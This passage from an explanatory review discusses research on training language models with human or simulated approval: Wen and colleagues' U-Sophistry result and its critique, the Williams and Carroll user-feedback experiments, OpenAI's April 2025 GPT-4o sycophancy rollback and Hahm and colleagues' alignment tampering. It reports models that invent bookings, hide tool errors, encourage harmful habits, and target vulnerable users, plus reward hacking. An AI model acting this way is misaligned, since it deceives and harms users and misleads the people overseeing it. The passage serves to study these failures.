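
Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, the questions with the general reward. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they made several changes at once. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a later 8-billion-parameter model that can read much longer texts. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before it answered, whereas the original had asked for the answer first.

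Accuracy now rose from 49 per cent to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it fell from about 52 to about 50. The model also stopped favouring one letter. It learned to answer correctly because doing so had become a good way to earn reward.

To measure the effect of using the full story, they ran the new model and prompts with the story cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full story made a very large difference to whether the model learned the task.

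The same run conflicts with their claim that the reward hacking in the original was entirely due to the missing text. When they restored the missing-text faults, reward hacking didn't come back, so it must also have depended on the older model or the older prompts. They didn't test which. They answer that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappears with a newer model or with slightly more realistic prompts. That is a fair criticism, but a different one from the claim about missing text.

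Much also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues use the term when the training reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues had made the weaker claim that approval rises while accuracy hardly changes. A model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance would not count as reward hacking under Chandna and colleagues' definition, but it would still be an example of U-Sophistry.

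Nobody showed the corrected model's answers to people, so its false positive rate is unknown. Chandna and colleagues reason, as the original paper does, that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. If accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the false positive rate still rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as it did in the original experiment, evaluators would catch a much smaller share of the errors. The number of wrong answers that won approval would still fall, from about 24 to about 20 in every 100 answers, because there would be fewer errors overall.

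The new prompts also tell the model that a checker will compare its quotations with the story and mark each as verified or unverified, and they tell the reward model not to trust the unverified ones. Invented quotations were among the main tricks in the original experiment. The corrected run therefore gave the reward model a check on quotations as well as more text, much as white lines helped people judge the robot hand's distance from the ball. The run is good evidence that such help works, but it doesn't show how the same model would behave where nobody checks quotations.

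The corrected run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, a lot of computing for an academic group, and Chandna and colleagues could do only one run at a time. They acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive.

### The reply

The version of the post on the forum LessWrong ends with a response by the original researchers. They defend the code as a reasonable design and don't deny what it does.

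They say they deliberately hid the story from the reward model, to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. This argument has some merit. An ordinary reader needs perhaps a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators had three minutes. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model hadn't been able to read the whole story either.

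But Chandna and colleagues point out that the people in the earlier study had help from debates between models and from a tool that verified quotations, so they could tell when a model had made one up. The reward model had no such help. The defence is even weaker for the general reward, because people who vote on Chatbot Arena wrote the prompt themselves and know what is in it, while the reward model fitted to their votes had to score answers about a story it had never seen.

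Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper mentions these choices nowhere, which is slightly too strong. An appendix lists the inputs at each stage of training, and for the questions it gives only the question, the options and, where relevant, the answer and argument. A careful reader could have noticed that the passage was missing. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission, and neither the list nor the main text mentions that the model received the first few hundred tokens of each story.

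The reply about the shortened stories is that popular training software commonly cuts text, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to do so. This shows that such a fault could occur in practice. But it's hardly good practice to train a model on questions when it can't see the material needed to answer most of them, and a developer who noticed would presumably fix the problem.

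The original researchers defend the word "unintended" by saying they never prompted the model to deceive, gave it deceptive examples to imitate or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that a hackable reward doesn't by itself make the result intentional, since ordinary reward models are hackable too. They seem to be right. Nothing in the code calls for lying, and the people who were misled had different information and abilities from the system that computed the reward.

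In making that case, though, they describe the work as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw so they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. The paper had instead contrasted its own "standard, innocuous practices" with an earlier study that used rewards designed for hacking. The reply concedes that intention is a matter of degree and that where to draw the line is debatable. Once the flaws in the reward are part of the design, the experiment still shows how such flaws affect people's judgement, but it no longer shows how common they are.

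The reply doesn't discuss the corrected run or the models' habit of answering with one letter.

### What is left of each result

The human measurements are not in dispute. In all three set-ups, evaluators with the passage or the code in front of them approved more wrong answers after the models' training than before it.

Little else remains of the original result for the questions with the general reward. This set-up was the closest to ordinary RLHF, because its reward model was trained on a large and widely used collection of human preferences. Training left accuracy flat in the original set-up but raised it by more than 20 points in a better one, so the original result can't show what training on Chatbot Arena preferences normally does.

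The task-specific result has the same faults and one more, since its reward model had no access to the stories even during its own training. Nobody has published a corrected run, and Chandna and colleagues see no reason why it would avoid the same problems. Still, the result shows that a judge with no access to the facts can train a model whose arguments also mislead people who have access to them but are short of time. That matters for any task where the evaluator has to take most of the evidence on trust.

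The programming result holds up best. The limits on length affected a minority of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, though they did not repeat the training with the faults corrected. The result has other weaknesses, since only ten people judged the programs and the reward came from a hand-made rule rather than human ratings. It supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: if training rewards a program for passing the sort of check a hurried person makes, the model learns to write wrong programs that hurried people approve.

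### Related findings since 2025

Papers still cite the experiment as established. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists it as evidence that people reward the wrong features, along with findings that they favour long answers and answers that agree with them. Several newer studies address parts of the claim, but none of the results below compares how often people judge wrong answers to be correct before and after RLHF.

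*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared how often a model used four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the top satisfaction rating of 5, a reported increase of 48 per cent. All four kinds became more frequent on a benchmark that simulates a marketplace. This resembles the pattern Wen and colleagues described, with satisfaction and misleading content rising together. But a high satisfaction score doesn't show whether the rater came to believe something false.

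*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tests the incentive more directly. It used 1,221 games based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with 1,121 of them for training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, played the prosecutor. After each message, a juror reported how likely it was to convict, and training rewarded the prosecutor for moving the juror towards conviction. Over 100 training steps, false information and misrepresentation became significantly more common, especially against jurors who were harder to persuade. The finding supports the view that rewarding a model only for what its listener believes also rewards it for creating false beliefs. But because persuasion was the stated goal, the experiment can't show that developers who reward helpfulness get the same result by accident.

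There is better evidence from people on persuasion in general. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, in which later training and prompting increased persuasiveness far more than model size did. If that carries over to arguments for wrong answers, the small size of the models in the 2024 experiment may matter less than how they were trained. But that study concerned political opinions, which have no agreed correct answer, and its participants weren't checking answers against a passage or testing a program.

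*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined how strongly ordinary human preferences push a model in this direction by measuring whether people prefer replies that validate what the user has said. People often preferred such replies in Chatbot Arena, the source of the general reward, and in HH-RLHF, a collection of hired workers' choices published by Anthropic. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, they often preferred the less validating reply. The average effect was small, and it was often largest where the user was right. A reward model trained on such data might still learn to reward agreement in general, when people had only been rewarding agreement with true claims.

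## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge their models' answers. A company with a chatbot can also collect ratings from its own users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. These ratings are free, they keep coming as long as people use the product, and companies have commercial reasons to want them high. But a chatbot may have a lot of information about the person rating it, which can help it win approval it doesn't deserve. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on the ratings of simulated users.

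### Four settings with simulated users

The main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the conversations at the start. Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected problems:

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do | Starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit | 76,800 |
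| Booking | A request for a table, room, flight or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure | 12,800 |
| Advice | Doubts about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks | 25,600 |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's ideology | Agree, however extreme the view | 12,800 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the starting situations. In three of the settings, a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicted how the user would rate the replies from 1 to 10. Its ratings weren't realistic enough in the advice setting, so OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated those replies instead. Each conversation contained only one or two replies from the model being trained.

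In each round of training, the model held a new batch of conversations, and a program ranked them by rating. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, then made replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely. KTO suits this kind of data because chatbot users usually rate one reply at a time, while standard RLHF needs comparisons between two. The updated model went into the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

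Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO can only select from replies the model happens to produce and doesn't search for clever strategies. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

### How the model learned to lie about bookings

In the booking setting, only the model sees the error message when the booking tool fails. In the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, Williams and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a weekend pass for a film festival. The model queries the ticket system and gets an error, along with an instruction not to provide incorrect information. Its general instructions also forbid it to give ticket details that didn't come from a successful query, but they add that the user won't know about an error unless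 the model mentions it.

Before training, the model told the user there was a slight technical issue and that it would try again. Honest replies like this tended to get low ratings, partly because the simulated rater's instructions included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors."

However, some honest replies dwell on the error, while others pass over it quickly. If the vaguer ones get better ratings, they make up more of the thumbs-up examples, and the next round begins with a model that is slightly vaguer about errors. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up such small differences. By the end of training, the model claimed to have found the festival and offered the user a weekend pass for $50 that it had invented. In another conversation, it told a user that it had booked a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary dinner, although the reservation system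 was down.

The model also learned two less blatant ways to avoid admitting an error. It sometimes questioned whether the user should make the trip, and sometimes acted as if it had never tried to book, for instance by asking for more details.

The false bookings are a clear case of misled approval. A real couple would withdraw their thumbs-up when they found no table at the restaurant, but the simulated conversation ends before then. Like the agent that kept errors out of a log, the booking model benefits from the evaluator's limited view. It can also tell the evaluator something false, a possibility that Lang and colleagues left out of their analysis.

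Williams and colleagues also gave some trained models a scratchpad for writing down reasoning that the user doesn't see. In a conversation about a flight to Bali, the booking model wrote that "Mentioning the error is not helpful" and that it wanted the user to feel more confident about the trip. With the scratchpad, it no longer invented flight details, but it still didn't mention the error. Models trained in the therapy setting nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. In one extreme test, the model was given notes that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. It advised him against taking it in only one of 20 attempts.

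Williams and colleagues are cautious about taking these notes as proof that the model meant to mislead people, because what a model writes in a scratchpad may not reflect the process that produces its answer. They call the pattern motivated reasoning, since the model finds a justification for whatever training rewarded. The models had no scratchpad during training, so training didn't directly reward these justifications.

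### When only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two groups of users. Notes described users in one group, whom they call gameable or vulnerable, as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and users in the other as independent. The chatbot could read these notes, much as a commercial chatbot can use its memory of past conversations.

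The groups also rated replies differently. If the problem was overspending, the instructions for the simulated rater said that a vulnerable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and an independent user would like it to advise against overspending.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful replies and to behave well with everyone else. Williams and colleagues showed this with two versions of a restaurant worker named Mateo, who sent the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes about Mateo described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

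An invented example shows why training favours this split. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them vulnerable. An independent user gives a sensible reply an 8 and a harmful one a 2, while a vulnerable user gives the sensible reply a 4 and the harmful one a 9.

| How the chatbot behaves | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly with everyone | 7.92 | 0% |
| Harmfully with everyone | 2.14 | 100% |
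| Harmfully with vulnerable users only | 8.02 | 2% |

The last policy gets the best average. A developer who compared it with the first would see satisfaction rise by a tenth of a point and might take this for a small improvement. Reading 50 random conversations might not help either, because there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of them came from a vulnerable user. Carroll (2024) described the result similarly in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, saying that reward went up and the harmful behaviour appeared "very rarely".

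Reporting the two groups separately would expose the problem, since every vulnerable user in the example gets a harmful reply. But the developer would have to know how to divide the users. In a follow-up experiment, Williams and colleagues removed the references to gullibility from the notes, which then differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Evidently it can do this without any concept of vulnerability, as long as something predicts who will reward a harmful reply, and few developers would think to divide users by a trait like favourite colour.

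Targeting depends on having some clue about which users are vulnerable. With the ratings in the example, a harmful reply gains 5 points if the user is vulnerable and loses 6 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 6/11, or about 55 per cent. If only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, a chatbot that knew nothing about them would get higher ratings by treating them all sensibly. Williams and colleagues tested a version in which both groups had identical starting messages and notes, so the model had to learn from the conversation. It still targeted vulnerable users, but less accurately, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with them and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Half of the users were vulnerable in both this version and the one with favourite colours, so neither shows how well the model would use such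 clues to find a group of 2 per cent.

Hired annotators are somewhat safer than users because a model needs a clue about a person to tailor its tricks to them. The model usually knows nothing about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model, since they may reveal things about themselves.

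### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data from HH-RLHF and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, into each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried asking it a general question about harm, giving it a long list of principles, and having it score conversations on a five-point scale, with anything above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they used the conversations it rejected as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

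In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those left after filtering were much milder, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases. In the booking and advice settings, filtering failed because the judge had trouble recognising the harmful behaviour.

The booking results show that filtering can make misleading behaviour subtler. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But admitting an error still got poor ratings, so the model learned to talk users out of booking. It agreed with the film fan that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer before paying for a weekend pass. This could pass for considerate advice, and the user would have no reason to suspect that the ticket system had failed.

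The judge could have noticed, because it was given the error message and told that the user couldn't see it and that hiding an error counts as deception. Williams and colleagues had expected filtering to fail only in this setting, and only if they hid the error from the judge. A judge can identify a false claim about a booking by comparing it with the error message, but a discouraging remark about subtitles doesn't contradict anything. To identify what is wrong with it, the judge has to infer why the model is making it now.

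### What standard tests detected

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models. The first measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether a model is more positive about a poem, argument or solution when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, the model completes each sentence 25 times, and the score is how often at least one completion is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

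| Model | Shifts its answers | Shifts its feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that training on user feedback often has no effect on these scores. The booking model's scores did not change. But the therapy model whose users were all vulnerable got worse on two tests, with scores rising by about half, and the politics model also got worse on two. A careful developer might have investigated these results. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored marginally better than the original, so a developer would have had no such warning.

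The model with added safety data is more worrying. It scored better than the original model on all three tests and had the best score in the table on two of them, although its behaviour in the therapy setting had hardly improved. A developer relying on these tests could easily choose it as the safest.

None of the tests involves a failed booking or a user who asks for encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues still had some reason to expect the tests to detect such behaviour, because what the models learned often carried over to other settings. For example, the model trained to give risky advice also lied consistently about bookings, although its training had not involved any. Yet it scored better than the original model on all three tests. A test designed around the training situations would probably have been better at detecting the behaviour, but only the developer is likely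 to know what those situations were.

### No real users

The main limitation is that language models rated all of these conversations in place of real people, following instructions from Williams and colleagues on what to reward. The experiments therefore can't show how many people would approve of harmful advice, or how a real user would react to being steered away from a film festival. Some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, simulated users who did something risky went on to enjoy it. One simulated transplant patient skipped a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection and reported feeling liberated.

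Williams and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it is. The 2 per cent result supports their case because the behaviour emerged even when only a small minority of users rewarded harmful replies. The experiments are good evidence that a model trained on user approval will learn to find and exploit such a minority if it can recognise its members. It remains uncertain whether real vulnerable users are as easy to recognise as the simulated ones, and whether they reward harm as consistently.

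They also cite the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment as independent support. That support is weaker now that Carroll has co-written the 2026 challenge to the experiment.

An experiment with real people would be expensive and, for topics like drug addiction, hard to justify. But companies do train on their users' ratings. Williams and colleagues observed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, though they didn't establish that this training was the cause. A few months later, OpenAI gave a clearer account of how users' ratings can affect a commercial system.

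### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

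OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

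An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The primary signal scores an honest reply 7 and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal scores them 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20 per cent, the honest reply wins by 6.8 to 5.8. At 50 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5. The flattering reply wins at any weight above 40 per cent, although the scores from each signal stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

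OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the thumbs signal removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery it caused. The company called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It is also somewhat unclear how new the practice was. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it presented the reward signal as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added such a reward, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

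Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI gave this result more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

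The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because, along with preferences and usage, it counted thumbs ratings, which training had already rewarded. Averaging the results could also have hidden serious harm to a minority of users, and 2 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be 10 million people. But OpenAI didn't report that the model had treated vulnerable users differently, and the flattery seems to have been widespread. OpenAI did find that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

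Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update. These measures address the release decision more than the incentive in training. However, in its first account, OpenAI did promise to change the feedback itself by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might penalise praise that people later regret, but Carroll and colleagues' work on training horizons suggests it could also reward slower forms of influence.

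### Flattery that people enjoy

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic AI as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, sometimes by exploiting evaluators' quirks to make its replies look better without improving them. Approval gained this way seems to come from misleading the evaluators. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the chatbot flattered users too much, so many people recognised the flattery. Others may have recognised it and enjoyed it anyway.

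A user might tell a chatbot that she plans to leave her job and open a candle shop. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, as it would call almost any plan, and she clicks thumbs-up.

One could say that the chatbot misled her, because calling a plan brilliant is a claim about the plan. If the praise makes her more confident in a weak plan, her approval depends partly on a false belief. Knowing that chatbots flatter people only partly protects her, because she would also have to know how much of the praise to ignore. Flattery can also affect her judgement through her mood, even if she doesn't believe it.

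But perhaps she had a bad day and wanted cheering up. She knows the chatbot would praise any plan and doesn't rely on its opinion, but she likes hearing it anyway. Then her thumbs-up accurately reflects what she enjoys, and nobody has deceived her. The flattery may still be bad for her, for instance if she stops asking friends who would be more critical. In that case, the developers were wrong to treat her enjoyment as a measure of how much the chatbot had helped her.

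As with the two flight assistants, the test is whether the user would withdraw her thumbs-up on learning that the chatbot praises nearly every plan. If she would, her approval was misled; otherwise, she sincerely approved of something that may be bad for her. OpenAI's thumbs data can't show how many users fall into each group, because a thumbs-up doesn't come with a reason.

The therapy experiments don't settle the question either. In one of them, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wants someone to tell her that it's all right to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model tells her that she is only borrowing against her future winnings and that nobody will notice. Her approval looks sincere because she gets the encouragement she asked for, but the reply also misleads her about what she is doing and what will follow. A real person might withdraw her approval if someone corrected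 those claims, whereas the simulated rater had simply been told to reward encouragement.

Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" to "feedback tampering" for what their models learned. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values, and think their models exploited flaws in how users already rated replies. "Gaming" fits the pharmacist's case well, since she wanted permission before the chatbot said anything. It also covers the false bookings, so it doesn't distinguish flattery from lies.

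Better information would correct the ratings of people who mistake flattery for an honest assessment, but not those of people who recognize the flattery and like it. To discourage flattery in the second case, developers have to reward something other than approval and accept that some users will be less satisfied. OpenAI took that position when it withdrew a model that its test users had liked. It also planned to let people choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. Someone who knowingly chose a flattering one would sincerely approve of it, but the pharmacist might well choose it too.

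## Models that influence the preference data they are trained on

When evaluators choose between two replies or give a thumbs-up, their feedback doesn't record why. In RLHF, the model in training usually also writes the replies that evaluators compare, so its tendencies determine what they can choose between. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that training can, as a result, strengthen a bias that no evaluator wanted. Suppose a model writes well only when it includes an advertisement. Evaluators pick the better-written replies, so training rewards the advertisements along with the writing.

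Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering. Despite what the name suggests, a model can do this without intending to interfere with its training, or even knowing that it is in training. The gridworld agent avoided correction because this raised its reward, but a model whose best replies happen to be its biased ones has no such motive. It skews the data just by producing those replies.

### What 100 comparisons teach a reward model

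In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives advice about running, and some of its responses promote a brand of shoe. Developers collect 100 comparisons, each between a response that promotes the brand and one that doesn't. The promotional response is clearer in 80 comparisons and less clear in the other 20. The evaluators care only about clarity, so they choose the promotional response in those 80.

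What the reward model learns from this depends on how well it can recognise clarity. If it can't do so at all, it can only use the brand to predict evaluators' choices. Under the usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices, an 80 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points, so the model gives the brand about 1.4 points. If the model recognises clarity perfectly, clarity explains all 100 choices. The brand then adds nothing to the score, because the 20 comparisons that the branded response lost show that evaluators don't choose the brand for its own sake.

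A real reward model is somewhere in between. Suppose it identifies the clearer response three times out of four. It then rates the plain response as clearer in 35 comparisons, correctly in 15 and incorrectly in 20. The evaluators chose the branded response in those 20, so the reward model predicts their choices best if it scores the branded response higher even when it rates the plain one as clearer. The fit again gives the brand 1.4 points.

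That is a sensible way to predict these labels, but it works badly as a training signal. Mentioning a brand is much easier than writing clearly. Once the chatbot mentions the brand in every response, the mention is no longer a sign of clarity, but the reward model still gives it extra points.

If the branded response had been clearer in all 100 comparisons, even a reward model that recognized clarity perfectly could have fit the choices equally well by rewarding clarity, the brand or any mixture of the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that nobody can separate the effects of features that always occur together, and that separating the effects of strongly correlated features takes large amounts of data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) demonstrated similar failures outside language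 models, on three benchmark tasks.

### A correlation planted by the experimenters

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias in the main experiment by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The biased examples had to be extremely accurate and safe, and to use the word "AI" in every sentence after the first. The unbiased examples had to order the user to do something harmful, without a warning. Hahm and colleagues also made the bias depend on a trigger, the ordinary phrase "can you". The resulting model used the word "AI" in 42.4 per cent of its responses to prompts containing the phrase and 11.8 per cent of its other responses.

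This model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four became a comparison. The winner was biased and the loser unbiased in 41.21 per cent of comparisons (about 2,110), while the reverse was true in 0.12 per cent (about 6). The reward model was therefore trained on far fewer counterexamples than the 20 in the running example. Keeping only the best and worst responses probably increased this imbalance, since it discards closer comparisons.

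When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of responses with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" in 79.4 per cent of cases, so it did not favour the word itself. They also asked 20 people to pick the best and worst responses to 1,000 of the prompts. People chose a biased response as best and an unbiased one as worst in 36.05 per cent of the usable cases, and did the opposite in 1.31 per cent.

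### How far the bias grew

Hahm and colleagues tried two training methods, PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). They also tried best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

| Starting model | Method | Responses with "AI", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | PPO or DPO | 19.4% → 100% |
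| Main model | Best of 16 | 20% → 60% |
| Same, but trained without a trigger | Best of 16 | 45.4% → 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1, with the bias planted | Best of 16 | 24.4% → 78.2% |
| Biased responses only slightly better | Best of 16 | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Biased responses no better | Best of 16 | no increase |

Only about a fifth of HH-RLHF prompts contain "can you", so a rate of 100 per cent means training spread the habit well beyond prompts with that trigger. The last two rows are the most informative because they link the growth to the difference in quality and show that a small difference is enough to produce it.

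Hahm and colleagues planted nine other biases in the same way, and all nine grew under best-of-N sampling. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and three imitated drives that Omohundro had predicted, such as self-preservation. *Alignment Tampering* says in its plain-language summary that trained assistants came to "pursue hidden goals beyond what users asked for". This overstates the result, because the models produced the kind of sentences that GPT-4.1-mini had been instructed to write, and "resource acquisition" meant asking the user for more information or other resources.

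### Correct choices, wrong lesson

When an evaluator picks an accurate, safe answer that keeps mentioning AI over one that orders her to do something harmful, she makes the right choice and holds no false belief about which answer is better. She would make the same choice if someone pointed out the repeated word, unlike the traveller who learned about the hidden baggage fee. Her approval of that answer is genuine. But she rarely had the chance to choose an equally good answer without the word, and the mistake occurs later, when training turns her choices into a general rule.

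Some of the other biases could also mislead her. For example, an answer that mixes sound advice with claims that one sex is superior might persuade some evaluators of both. The survey of human judgements covered only the word "AI", so it provides no evidence about this.

A better reward model doesn't necessarily stop the bias from growing. Hahm and colleagues tried best-of-N sampling with four public reward models that had never seen the skewed data. When two responses had similar content, these reward models usually preferred the one without "AI". The bias still grew because, in this case, the biased responses of the model they sampled from were better than its other responses.

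Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem that explains why. Let g be 1 for a response with some trait and 0 for any other. Let U be the proportion of the model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than this one. Then

change in the trait's frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when responses with the trait tend to have higher values of U^(N−1). For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring responses. The trait therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the model's own best-scoring responses, regardless of how the reward model would score it elsewhere. If a fifth of a model's responses were biased and these always scored highest, the best of 16 responses would be biased 97 per cent of the time. The same would happen if the scores were a perfect measure of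 accuracy and safety.

Hahm and colleagues isolated the effect of the skewed data by using it to train reward models for two small models that lacked the planted correlation. After PPO, the frequency of "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. The data alone can therefore pass on the bias, but much more weakly than when the model's own good responses are also the biased ones.

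### Remedies that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward-modelling methods designed to resist misleading patterns. InfoRM is meant to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing response was written for a different prompt, so that features of winning responses also appear among the losers. The win rate below is the share of contests against the starting model that the trained model won, counting each tie as half a win.

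| Reward model, with PPO | Highest bias rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |

InfoRM and RRM slowed the growth of the bias but also lost much of the improvement in quality. WARM did nothing to limit the bias, probably because all the reward models it averaged were trained on the same skewed data. The bias grew under all three methods with best-of-N sampling.

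Collecting new comparisons during training had a similar drawback. Hahm and colleagues repeated the cycle five times, each time adding comparisons between responses from the best model so far. That model already used "AI" almost everywhere, so in most of the new pairs both responses contained the word, and these pairs gave no evidence for or against it. In the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly, but so did the win rate.

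The set-up may partly explain this trade-off. The planted model had learned to be either biased and helpful or unbiased and harmful, so a method that steered it away from the bias also steered it towards bad answers. An ordinary model can usually write a good answer without promoting a brand, so the same methods might do less damage to the quality of its answers.

A developer who knows which bias to look for can also penalise it. Shapira and colleagues, for example, derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Finding an unknown bias is harder. Hahm and colleagues had the model write 512 responses to each of 200 prompts and checked whether the responses to each prompt fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. The test flagged 50 prompts for the model with the planted bias and 2 for an ordinary model, but more than half of the 50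 didn't contain the trigger. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the 50 prompts, with 28 occurrences, but "of the" had 27, so a developer who didn't already know the trigger could easily have missed it.

### A habit that nobody planted

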